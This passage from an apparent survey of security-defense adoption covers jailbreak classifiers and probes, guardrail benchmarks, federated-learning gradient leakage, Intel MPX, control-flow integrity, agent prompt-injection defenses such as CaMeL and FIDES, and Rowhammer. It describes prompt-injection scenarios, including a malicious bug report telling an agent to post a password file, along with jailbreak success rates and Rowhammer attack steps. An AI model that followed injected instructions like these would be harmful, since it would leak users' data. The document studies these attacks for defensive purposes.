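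The figures for the final system come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally processes real traffic without its decisions affecting users. This gives much better evidence than a benchmark because it measures refusals on real requests. But a shadow deployment is still a test, and doesn't by itself show that the defense was on by default.

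### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind worked on the same idea for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. False positives are especially hard to avoid because an attacker's request can look much like a network defender's question or ordinary programming.

The main problem was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short harmful request in a large amount of code. Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal, and the simplest probe of this kind missed 99% of these attacks. Training on long prompts helped but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

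Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Their chosen design calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score of a harmful passage. It worked on long prompts even though they had trained it only on short ones.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
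|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier type of probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Neither handled disguised attacks well, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

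When choosing the threshold for blocking, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. The heavier weight follows from how rare attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, this weighting still treats one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 wrongly blocked requests.

Google put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. Because the probes run on Google's servers, users don't have to turn anything on. The error rates above were measured on test sets, not on the deployed system. At 10 million requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean about 70,000 wrong flags a day, but that rate comes from a test that used only coding prompts, so it can't be applied directly to all of Gemini's traffic.

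Both companies' work partly supports the translation claim. Linear probes date from 2016, and a well-known system for detecting objects in images used a cascade in 2001, so much of the saving came from applying old ideas to a new problem. But Anthropic needed a new way to train its probe, and Google needed a new design for long prompts. Companies that use a model only through its maker's online service can't copy the approach, because they have no access to the model's activations.

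### Comparing guardrails

Wang and colleagues tested their 13 setups against nine kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They measured how well each setup protected the model, how much delay and memory it added, and how often it blocked harmless prompts. Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average.

| Guardrail | How it works | Average attack success | Main drawback |
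|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, on the prompt | A language model reasons step by step before classifying | 13.5% | Long delay, most memory |
| WildGuard, on the prompt | A language model trained to classify | 14.3% | Over 10% false positives on harmless prompts that look harmful |
| SelfDefend, direct version | A second model looks for harmful parts of the prompt | 16.0% | 22.1% false positives on those prompts |
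| Prompt Guard | A small classifier | 16.3% | Let about 60% of attack prompts through |
| Perplexity Filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 23.9% | Almost no protection |

Attacks had a low success rate against Prompt Guard in large part because the model it was guarding refused many of the harmful prompts that got through. X-Teaming, an attack that uses several AI agents and builds up over a conversation, succeeded over 90% of the time against most guardrails.

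WildGuard wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless prompts that look harmful when it checked only the prompt, and under 5% when it also checked the answer. Checking both can therefore be more accurate, but it is slower, so an operator may have to choose between delaying responses for everyone and refusing more harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues ranked the guardrails by the average of five scores, two for protection and one each for delay, memory and false positives. GuardReasoner applied to the prompt had the lowest attack success but came last. The Perplexity Filter ranked above it because it was fast and rarely blocked anything. When all five scores count equally, a guardrail can therefore rank higher by doing very little. The separate measurements are more useful, since an operator can first rule out guardrails that don't protect enough and then compare the rest on delay, memory and false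 positives.

The tests also included too few ordinary prompts to measure low false-positive rates, which is what operators most need to know. With only 805 such prompts, a guardrail that blocked none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 0.4%, or nearly 40,000 wrong blocks a day in the earlier example. A sample of this size is enough to identify a bad guardrail, such as one that blocked 8.3% of ordinary prompts, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.3%. That requires a much larger sample of realistic traffic, which companies have and most academics don't.

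### Accuracy as the price of robustness

Guardrails leave the model unchanged. Before language models became widespread, much of the research on adversarial examples focused on making the model itself more robust, which usually made it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. For each batch of images, developers search for the small changes that most increase the model's errors, then train the model to label the altered images correctly. The search usually takes several steps, and each takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps takes about 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. The model's accuracy on unaltered images also tends to fall, because it has to stop relying on subtle patterns that help it label those images but that an attacker can easily alter.

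Randomized smoothing moves most of the cost to the time of use. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. In return, it can guarantee that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the result:

guaranteed radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, measured as the Euclidean distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 color image, shifts each color value by less than half of one of its 256 brightness levels. More noise can give a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. Estimating p precisely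 takes many copies, and researchers often used 100,000 per image.

Neither method has disappeared. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with work up to May 2026, still lists adversarial training among current defenses for language models. In its most common form today, which is simpler than the original, developers collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. Sharma and colleagues note that this is common for leading models, but in their early experiments what the model learned did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. That was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

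Randomized smoothing has had less practical influence. Zhang notes that methods with guarantees for small models often don't scale well to larger ones. SmoothLLM applies a similar idea to language models by randomly changing characters in several copies of a prompt and taking a vote on the answers. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it cut the success rate of one attack, which adds a string of odd characters to the prompt, from 13% to 2%. But the average success rate across all nine attacks was 30.3%, higher than with no guardrail, because one multi-turn attack succeeded far more often with SmoothLLM in place.

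### Gradients that leak training data

Some defenses reduce accuracy little or not at all. Federated learning lets many devices or organizations, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Google's phone keyboard uses it. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the updated weights or a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight.

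The gradient a client sends can reveal the client's data. In the usual attack, the server starts with random data, computes the gradient that data would produce, and compares it with the client's. It then repeatedly adjusts the data to make the two gradients match. If this works, the adjusted data resembles the client's private images or text. The server can sometimes work out the labels directly from the gradient, and labels can be sensitive too, for example if they record what someone bought.

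Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, found that the risk of a server reconstructing a client's training data from its model updates is much smaller in realistic conditions than many attack papers suggest. Those papers often assume that a client puts all its data into one batch and updates the model once. In practice, a client with 1,000 photos might train on batches of 50 and go through them all five times, which makes 100 updates, and the server sees only their combined effect. Du and colleagues proved that reconstruction gets harder as the number of updates grows. They also found that the attacks worked only in the early stages of training and failed to recover the details containing the most private information.

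Stronger attacks need extra information or control over the model. Some assume that the server knows the client's training settings or the statistics of its data. Others have the server tamper with the model, which clients can detect, so that the data leaves a clearer trace. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) had already pointed out that one leading attack relied on two strong assumptions.

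Clients can weaken the attacks further by altering the gradient before sending it. Quantization rounds each number to fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Researchers developed both largely to reduce the data clients send, so these defenses can save bandwidth instead of adding overhead. Du and colleagues tested four ways of altering gradients and concluded that even simple ones can defend against the leading attacks while maintaining the model's accuracy.

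Zhang is more cautious about the same research, arguing that quantization and sparsification need careful tuning for each deployment to avoid an unacceptable loss of quality. The two views are compatible, since rounding too heavily or dropping too many numbers removes information the model needs to learn. The techniques already exist, so the remaining work is mostly finding settings that suit each system. But if ordinary training already defeats most of these attacks, a company without a dedicated defense may not be exposing its users to much extra risk.

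## Fitting a defense into existing software and work

A defense can be fast and accurate and still go unused because adding it requires too many other changes. Integration effort is the work each party must do to adapt its code, interfaces, tools and habits to the defense. Benchmarks rarely measure this effort, because researchers run them after getting the program to work with the defense.

| Kind of cost | Example | Who does the work |
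|---|---|---|
| Source changes | Rewriting code that relies on a trick the defense forbids | Application developers |
| Recompiling | Rebuilding a program and its libraries with a new compiler option | Everyone who ships part of the program |
| Clashes with unprotected libraries | A library built without the defense hands back data in a form the defense can't check | Library maintainers and application developers |
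| Broken programs | A correct program crashes because it does something the defense treats as an attack | Users at first, then developers |
| Changed habits | A person has to approve each command an AI agent wants to run | Developers and users |

A defense is easier to deploy if it can protect one component at a time. Suppose a program uses 20 libraries from different maintainers, and each maintainer independently has a 90% chance of rebuilding their library with the defense within a year. If the defense needs all 20 libraries, the chance that it works by the end of the year is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it works library by library, on average 18 of them will be protected by then. Stack cookies work this way, since each protected function checks a random value on its stack before it returns, even if the rest of the program is unprotected. However, an attacker can look for the unprotected parts.

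### Intel MPX

Intel announced Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in 2013 and included it in processors from late 2015. It was meant to stop C and C++ programs from reading or writing outside the intended block of memory, with hardware doing work that had made earlier bounds checkers slow. Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues (2017), in *Intel MPX Explained*, describe how it worked:

1. When a program created an array or another object, an instruction stored its lowest and highest valid addresses in a special register.
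2. Before each access, the program compared the address with both limits.
3. If the address was outside them, the processor raised an error, which could stop the program.
4. The processor had only four of these registers, so the program kept most limits in tables in memory. When it loaded a pointer, it also had to look up that pointer's limits.

Intel had tried to make MPX easy to adopt. Developers could turn it on with a couple of compiler options. Older processors ignored the new instructions, so a company could ship the same program to everyone. Protected code could also use unprotected libraries. If a library changed a pointer, the processor detected that the stored limits no longer matched and let the pointer access any address.

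That last choice kept programs running but left some pointers unchecked. The video encoder x264, for example, allocated all its memory through a function that MPX's supporting library didn't cover. The resulting pointers had no limits, so MPX didn't protect the program, even though all of it had been compiled with MPX.

Oleksenko and colleagues tested MPX on 38 benchmark programs, using Intel's compiler and the free compiler GCC. They compared it with AddressSanitizer, a software tool that finds memory errors.

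| | MPX, Intel's compiler | MPX, GCC | AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown | About 50% | About 150% | Similar to MPX with Intel's compiler |
| Memory use, compared with no protection | 2.1 times | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| Programs that ran correctly, out of 38 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Detects overflows from one field of an object into the next | Yes | Yes, though some need an extra setting | No |
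| Detects use of memory after the program frees it | No | No | Often |

The hardware was no faster than software for two reasons. Part of each check could run on only one of the processor's execution units, so checks had to wait for one another. Looking up limits in memory was also slow, because it took two extra memory reads and the tables competed with the program's own data for cache space.

MPX's effect on real servers varied. Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory, handled only about half as many requests. The Apache web server lost less than 5% of its throughput, but the network was the bottleneck in that test, so the processor had spare capacity. Apache's memory use also rose almost thirteenfold.

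Many programs broke because they used common C idioms that MPX didn't allow. For example, a programmer may declare a name field at the end of a record as one character long, then reserve enough memory for the whole name. MPX limited access to the one declared character, so it treated reading the second as an overflow. Seven of the 38 programs used such arrays, and Oleksenko and colleagues had to fix them by hand. Developers could instead turn off the limits on individual fields, but MPX then missed overflows within a record.

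MPX had a worse problem with multithreaded programs, which run parts of their work at the same time. It loaded a pointer and its limits in separate steps, so if another thread changed both in between, the program ended up with the old pointer and the new limits. The program could then crash when there was no overflow, or let a real one through. Oleksenko and colleagues produced both failures in a small test program but saw neither in the standard benchmarks.

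One test of MPX's protection used a program that attacks itself in many ways. Without MPX, 64 attacks worked on the version built with GCC. With MPX at its default settings, 41 still worked, partly because a bug erased the limits on pointers whenever the program copied memory. Two extra settings stopped all 64, but one of them also made the processor keep limits on pointers that had passed through unprotected libraries. Those limits were often wrong, and 34 of the 38 benchmark programs failed with this setting on.

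### Why MPX disappeared

GCC's developers lost patience with MPX first. When one of them pointed out that Intel staff were still fixing problems with it, Biener (2017), in *Deprecate MPX for GCC 7*, replied that building GCC itself with MPX had been "broken since forever", that nobody seemed to use it, and that it was a heavy maintenance burden. A year later, the Linux maintainer Gleixner (2018), in *x86: The future of MPX*, passed on a report that Intel had not properly maintained GCC's MPX support for two or three years. He asked how the kernel's support could be useful or even testable without a compiler that supported MPX.

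GCC 9.1 dropped MPX in 2019. That July, Hansen (2019), an Intel engineer, proposed removing it from Linux as well in *x86: start the MPX removal process*. Hansen explained that applications had to be recompiled to use MPX, that developers had had compiler support for only a short time, and that the benefits no longer justified the work of maintaining it. Larabel (2020), in *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up*, reported that the last of the code would be removed in Linux 5.6. LLVM, the other major free compiler project, had only ever supported some of the MPX instructions, and MaskRay (2021) removed that support in *Remove little support we had for MPX*.

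The loss of compiler support was the immediate cause, but few people had wanted MPX in the first place. Slowness alone doesn't explain this, since AddressSanitizer was about as slow and developers adopted it widely for testing. For testing, MPX detected overflows within objects better than AddressSanitizer did, but it broke programs and missed uses of freed memory. For production, its overhead was far above the rough limit of 10%. Checking only writes cut the slowdown to about 18% with Intel's compiler, but five programs still broke, and this mode can't catch bugs that leak data by reading out of bounds.

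Poor compatibility was therefore probably the main reason developers didn't adopt MPX for testing, the one use for which it was fast enough. In production, the effects of poor compatibility and slow speed are harder to separate, because developers might have had a reason to fix their code if the overhead had been 5%.

MPX does not fit the translation claim well, because Intel had already manufactured the hardware and arranged compiler and operating-system support, steps that most academic defenses never reach. Oleksenko and colleagues thought later versions could fix the slow instructions and compiler bugs, but they considered the problems with threads and memory layout to be fundamental limits of the design that more engineering would not fix.

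### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can go when it calls through a stored pointer or returns from a function. It became more widely used than MPX, partly because designers could make it less strict by defining the allowed destinations less precisely.

The fine-grained version checks a function's type, meaning the number and kinds of values it takes and returns. Older C code often calls functions through pointers of a slightly different type. The mismatch is usually harmless, but a strict check stops the program. Google's version also works best when the compiler can analyze the whole program at once, which is difficult if some libraries come from other companies.

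Microsoft's Control Flow Guard needs much less information. Each protected component lists where its functions start, and a call may go to any of those places. If a component has no such list, calls can go anywhere in its code, so old and new components can run together.

Intel's hardware design combines the two approaches. *Mitigations* describes its protection as fine-grained for returns and coarse for calls. Returns are easier to check with precision because each has only one correct destination, the instruction after the call. The processor can store a second copy of that address on a shadow stack and compare the two, without needing any information about the functions' types. For calls, it checks only for a marker that the compiler has placed at the destination.

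Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and 40 of them have the type that a particular call expects. An attacker who controls the pointer can choose from all 10,000 under the coarse rule but only 40 under the fine one.

However, the stricter version doesn't stop every attack. The 2017 panel described in *Mitigations* noted that browsers compile JavaScript into new machine code as they run, which lets an attacker influence the code itself. In an operating-system kernel, an attacker may be able to gain full control just by changing a stored user ID, without redirecting any call. The panelists agreed that control-flow integrity makes attacks harder but said it was difficult to measure by how much. This makes it hard to persuade a company to fix its code for the stricter check.

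Intel has sold processors with these features since 2020, and Linux has supported shadow stacks for ordinary programs since 2023. Even so, Erlingsson described the use of control-flow integrity as an exception in 2025. The fine-grained version has done best in software such as Android's kernel, where one organization can compile all the code and fix whatever breaks.

### Separating instructions from data in AI agents

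AI agents have a similar problem with old and new components. An agent uses tools written by many people and reads emails, web pages and files that anyone might have written. A filter or extra training can make the model less likely to follow a prompt injection hidden in any of these, but attackers may find wording that still works.

Designs based on information-flow control instead limit what the agent can do after reading untrusted text. Many build on the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the pattern as a privileged model that plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads the data but can't call tools.

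CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a way to track data through the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains its main parts, which would work as follows if a user asked an agent to pay an invoice that a colleague had emailed:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
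2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns those two values.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy that decides whether an account number from that source is acceptable.

If the email also tells the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the agent doesn't do it, because the model that makes the plan never reads the email. But the attacker could still change the account number, so the dual-model pattern isn't enough by itself, and CaMeL also checks the data.

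This protection makes some tasks harder or impossible. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in its evaluation with a provable guarantee. Agents without the defense also fail some tasks, so it doesn't account for all of the remaining 23%. The design is least suited to requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the privileged model can't write a plan without reading the list.

The tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets a value to 1 only if a secret answer is yes. If the answer is no, the program skips that line, and CaMeL labels the value as if it had nothing to do with the secret. Anyone who sees the value can still work out the answer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, inherits this flaw. It also describes a leak through retries, in which an attacker learns something from whether each attempt fails. One leaked bit may not matter, but more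 retries can reveal more of the secret.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a Microsoft design that is less rigid because it can let the main model read untrusted text. FIDES gives data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may see it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind.

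An example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how the second label works. Alex's agent reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. The set of people allowed to see a reply based on both is:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send that reply to Marco without asking, even if nobody has tried to attack it.

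Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) applies the same method to an agent that sorts bug reports. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent may follow them and read the file, but its context (everything the model has read so far) is then labeled "private". The software blocks the comment because the posting tool accepts only public data.

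By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one. This adds a second model call, although the main model has less text to process. The agent has to work from summaries instead of the original text.

Most of the integration work goes into the labels. For each new tool server, Microsoft's experimental gateway needs a description of each tool's output, a function that works out the output's labels, and a policy. Tools can pass labels in an optional field that older software ignores, so developers can add them to one server at a time. But if a developer forgets to label a data source in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the software treats it as trusted and public. MPX involved a similar compromise, because it let pointers from unprotected libraries access any memory address.

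With strict labels, once the agent reads an untrusted bug report, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report from its context. The software may then block or flag actions that have nothing to do with the report.

### Approval fatigue

Most current agents rely on people to catch dangerous actions, so they ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. A single programming task can lead to dozens of requests, and users may develop approval fatigue and start approving them without reading them.

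*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The falling attention is more worrying, because a dangerous request late in a long session is more likely to be approved.

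Companies have several ways to reduce the number of permission prompts from AI agents. An "always allow" button saves time, but each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Anthropic reports that running commands in a sandbox, which restricts their access to files and the network, cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox with fixed rules can't distinguish an ordinary request to a website from one that hides a password in the address.

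Flowsh applies information-flow control to the command line, where a command's effects are hard to predict. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes. If the labels allow the changes, Flowsh applies them; otherwise, it asks the user. A request to a website can't be undone, so Flowsh checks it before sending it. Existing command-line programs need no labels of their own, so most of the integration work moves into one component.

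Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. On 17 office-type tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a standard test of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, but its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without user approvals, none of the 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded.

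The reduction in approvals may be smaller in practice, because many products already request approval less often than the sandbox in this comparison, as their developers accept more risk. A company would also have to decide whether fewer interruptions are worth a loss of 8 to 10 points in completed tasks, which users would notice right away.

### A survey of 21 agent systems

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian compare the defenses researchers propose with those companies use. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and sorted the defenses into five categories.

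| Defense | Papers | Production systems | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on which files, tools or networks the agent can use | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Approval of actions while the agent runs | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labels on data or tools | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Intent anchoring checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request or, sometimes, the agent's past behavior. CaMeL and FIDES are in the trust-label category.

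The counts include weak versions of some defenses. In 5 of the 14 systems with written policies, at least one policy is only a text instruction to the model. Such a policy works only if the model follows it, and a prompt injection can override it.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that effort alone can't explain why neither trust labels nor intent anchoring has been adopted, since even the least demanding trust-label designs went unused and intent anchoring requires no extra effort from users. They suggest that people may not naturally think of data as trusted or untrusted, and that companies may struggle to sell protection nobody can see. An agent that refuses a request for no visible reason also frustrates users. They note that nobody has tested the explanations for why intent anchoring went unused.

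This argument covers the effort users make, but developers do much of the integration work. A company that adopts CaMeL has to rebuild its agent around two models and an interpreter, even if users never see a label. Some intent-anchoring designs run the task a second time with the user's request hidden and compare the results, which takes more computing. So adoption may still be low because these defenses are too much work.

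The zeros also depend on how Wang, Li and Tian classified the systems. They relied on public documents, so they could have missed defenses that companies keep secret. They excluded trust labels that users can't see, but counted academic intent-anchoring designs that users can't see either. Two researchers independently classified a 20% sample, and one classified the rest, which the other spot-checked.

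The papers were also very new. The oldest trust-label paper in the survey appeared in September 2024, about 19 months before the count. CaMeL appeared in March 2025 and FIDES two months later. Control-flow integrity took nine years to get from its first paper to production compilers, so a lack of adoption after a year or two is weak evidence that companies will never use a design.

Adoption has begun. On May 20, 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, one of the 21 systems in the survey. Developers have to turn it on, and Microsoft calls it experimental. GitHub's Copilot CLI, another of the 21, also has an experimental version of FIDES, which users enable with a setting. Microsoft says this version so far covers only some tools from GitHub's own server.

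GitHub also uses trust levels in Agentic Workflows, its service for automating work on software projects. GitHub bases the level of each piece of content on its author's relationship to the project and on whether the project has accepted the content into its main branch. The person who sets up the workflow chooses a minimum level, and the software removes any content below that level before the model can read it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes similar rules for what an agent may write. GitHub sets the levels from information it already has, so developers don't have to label each comment themselves.

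## Defenses that need new hardware

A defense built into a chip protects people only after they buy a machine with that chip, whereas Microsoft can send a software defense such as FIDES to developers overnight.

Chip designers have to settle how a defense works years before the chip goes on sale, and nobody can add circuits afterwards. The defense also takes up space on every chip. If it makes a chip 2% larger, the manufacturer gets roughly 2% fewer chips from each silicon wafer, which raises the cost for all buyers, including those nobody will ever attack. Companies whose parts have to work together first need a shared standard, which for memory chips they negotiate in JEDEC, an industry body. Operating systems, compilers and apps then have to use the new feature, and they may not, as happened with MPX.

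Old machines add to the delay. If owners replace the oldest fifth of all machines each year, and every new machine has the defense, 60% of machines still lack it two years after launch. Memory can also outlast the computer it was installed in. Large cloud companies have begun moving memory modules from retired servers into new ones, and Taneja and Qureshi (2026) warn in *From Fleet to Lab* that today's modules may stay in use for more than a decade. Those modules use DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, and are vulnerable to an attack that researchers described in 2014.

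### How Rowhammer works

The Rowhammer attack flips bits in a computer's main memory, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows. Their charges leak, so the memory controller, which sends commands from the processor to the memory, has every row refreshed on a schedule, every 32 milliseconds in DDR5. To read data, the chip opens a row, copies it into a buffer, and later closes it. Each opening slightly disturbs the charge in the neighboring rows. If a program opens a row often enough between two refreshes, some bits in the neighboring rows flip.

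An attacker can turn this into control of the machine. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM*, break the attack into steps:

1. The attacker gets the operating system to put something sensitive next to the attacker's own memory. A common choice is part of a page table, which determines what memory each program can reach.
2. The attacker's program reads its own rows over and over, bypassing the processor's cache so that every read opens a row in the memory chip.
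3. A bit flips in the page table. If it is the right bit, the program can now reach memory that belongs to the operating system.

The program never touches the data it changes, and the attack works even if none of the software has a bug.

*RowHammer and Beyond* (Mutlu, 2019) reports that the 2014 study tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them. The problem got worse as manufacturers packed cells closer together. In 2014, flipping a bit took about 140,000 openings of a neighboring row. By 2020, 4,800 openings of the rows on each side were enough for some chips. Taneja and Qureshi put the figure for DDR5 at 5,000 to 12,000, and an attacker has time for about 620,000 openings between refreshes.

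### A cheap defense in 2014

The 2014 paper also proposed a defense called PARA, short for probabilistic adjacent row activation. Each time the memory controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbors with a small probability p. It doesn't need to count or remember anything. The chance that a given neighbor gets no refresh while the attacker opens the row N times is:

(1 − p/2)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this probability is about 2 in 10^22. In simulations with p = 0.005, PARA slowed 29 benchmark programs by an average of 0.2%, and none by as much as 1%. So a defense with very low overhead existed from the start.

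PARA could not help machines people already owned, because the memory controller is hardware too. Computer makers could only refresh the memory more often, and several, including Apple, released updates that did this. Mutlu says that preventing every error in the 2014 tests would have required refreshing seven times as often. Memory already spent 1.4% to 4.5% of its time on refreshes, and the 2014 paper estimated that protecting the worst module would raise this to between 11% and 35%. A smaller increase takes less time but leaves the weakest chips exposed.

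Secrecy about chip layout hindered deployment in new machines. The controller has to know which rows are next to each other, but memory makers renumber rows inside the chip and, as Zhang and colleagues note, keep the layout confidential. The 2014 paper proposed that they disclose it. DDR5 avoids the problem with a command that lets the controller flag a suspicious row, after which the chip refreshes the adjacent rows. The layout stays secret, but the controller and the memory chip both have to support the command.

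PARA influenced products. *Retrospective* (2023), written by PARA's designers, says that Intel built a similar method into its memory controllers. But Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* notes that only some processors have had this kind of protection.

PARA's overhead also grew as memory became more fragile. With the original p of 0.001, an attacker who needs only 5,000 openings escapes about 8% of the time, so p has to be much higher. For chips that flip after 3,000 openings on each side, Taneja and Qureshi use p = 1/150. Each protective refresh pauses eight banks (sections of the memory that work separately) at once. If a program opens rows constantly, the simplest version wastes 28% of the memory's bandwidth. A newer method, in which the banks share these pauses, reduces the loss to 3.5%. Secrecy and the need for two industries to cooperate held PARA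 back at first, but further invention was also needed to keep its overhead low.

### Secret protections in memory chips

Memory makers added their own defense, Target Row Refresh (TRR), to DDR4, the generation before DDR5. TRR is a general name for circuits that detect rows being opened unusually often and refresh the neighboring rows. These circuits are inside the memory chip, so they work without the processor's help and without revealing the chip's layout. The manufacturers did not publish how the circuits worked.

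TRR can track only a few rows at a time. In 2020, an attack called TRRespass got around it by hammering so many rows at once that the chip failed to track the ones next to the attack's target. Chips also check for suspicious rows only at certain moments, so Blacksmith, published in 2022, hammered the rows next to its target hardest between checks and flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte.

Academic defenses failed too. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017) presented attacks that worked even against all the defenses of the time combined. One of them hammers a single row, which disproved the assumption that an attacker must hammer several. Anyone who had spent those years turning the published software defenses into products would have shipped protection that these attacks could defeat.

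TRR used small trackers partly to save chip area and power. An exact tracker for chips whose bits flip after 3,000 row openings would need 416 entries per bank, and the chip would have to search all of them each time it opened a row. Taneja and Qureshi say the area, power and complexity this requires are the main reason nobody has adopted the full design commercially. Manufacturers also kept their designs secret, so customers couldn't find out how much protection they had given up. SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the largest memory makers, published papers on their solutions only in 2023, nine years after the attack became public.

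The secret protections in DDR5 are better, but researchers have broken one of those too. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) worked out how they operate using test boards, paid for by Google, that send exact commands to DDR5 modules and record the responses. It found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to stay in step with the refreshes for thousands of intervals. The *Phoenix* attack does this by correcting itself whenever it falls out of step. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that the attack worked on 15 SK Hynix modules and gave full control of a computer in under two minutes.

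Owners of these modules are in the same position as owners in 2014. TechRadar's *New Phoenix RowHammer attack cracks open DDR5 memory defenses in minutes* points out that memory chips can't be patched and that the researchers recommend tripling the refresh rate. According to SecurityWeek, tripling the rate stops Phoenix but adds 8.4% overhead.

Secrecy probably slowed attackers down, since Phoenix took custom equipment and a lot of expert work. But secrecy didn't stop them, and it kept outsiders from finding the weaknesses before manufacturers sold the chips.

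### A counter for every row

The 2014 paper considered giving each row its own counter and rejected the idea as too expensive, because a system has millions of rows. Ten years later, JEDEC added this defense to the DDR5 standard as per-row activation counting, or PRAC. It works as follows:

1. Each row has extra cells that hold a count of how often the chip has opened it.
2. Whenever the chip closes the row, it reads the count, adds one and writes it back.
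3. If the count passes a limit, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller.
4. The controller pauses normal work and gives the chip time to refresh the neighbors.

Since every row has a counter, decoy rows can't push the important ones out of a tracker. But updating the count takes time. On a common type of DDR5, closing a row takes 16 nanoseconds without PRAC and 36 with it. If a program needs data from a row other than the open one, the chip has to close the old row, open the new one and fetch the data. Each step normally takes 16 nanoseconds, for a total of 48. With PRAC the total is 68, or 42% more.

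Estimates of how much this slows real programs vary widely. In *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined the simulator-based estimate behind much of the concern.

| Test | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier simulation | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| Same simulator with an error fixed | 5.8% | Not given |
| Intel desktop computer using PRAC's timings | 1.06% | 3.28% |

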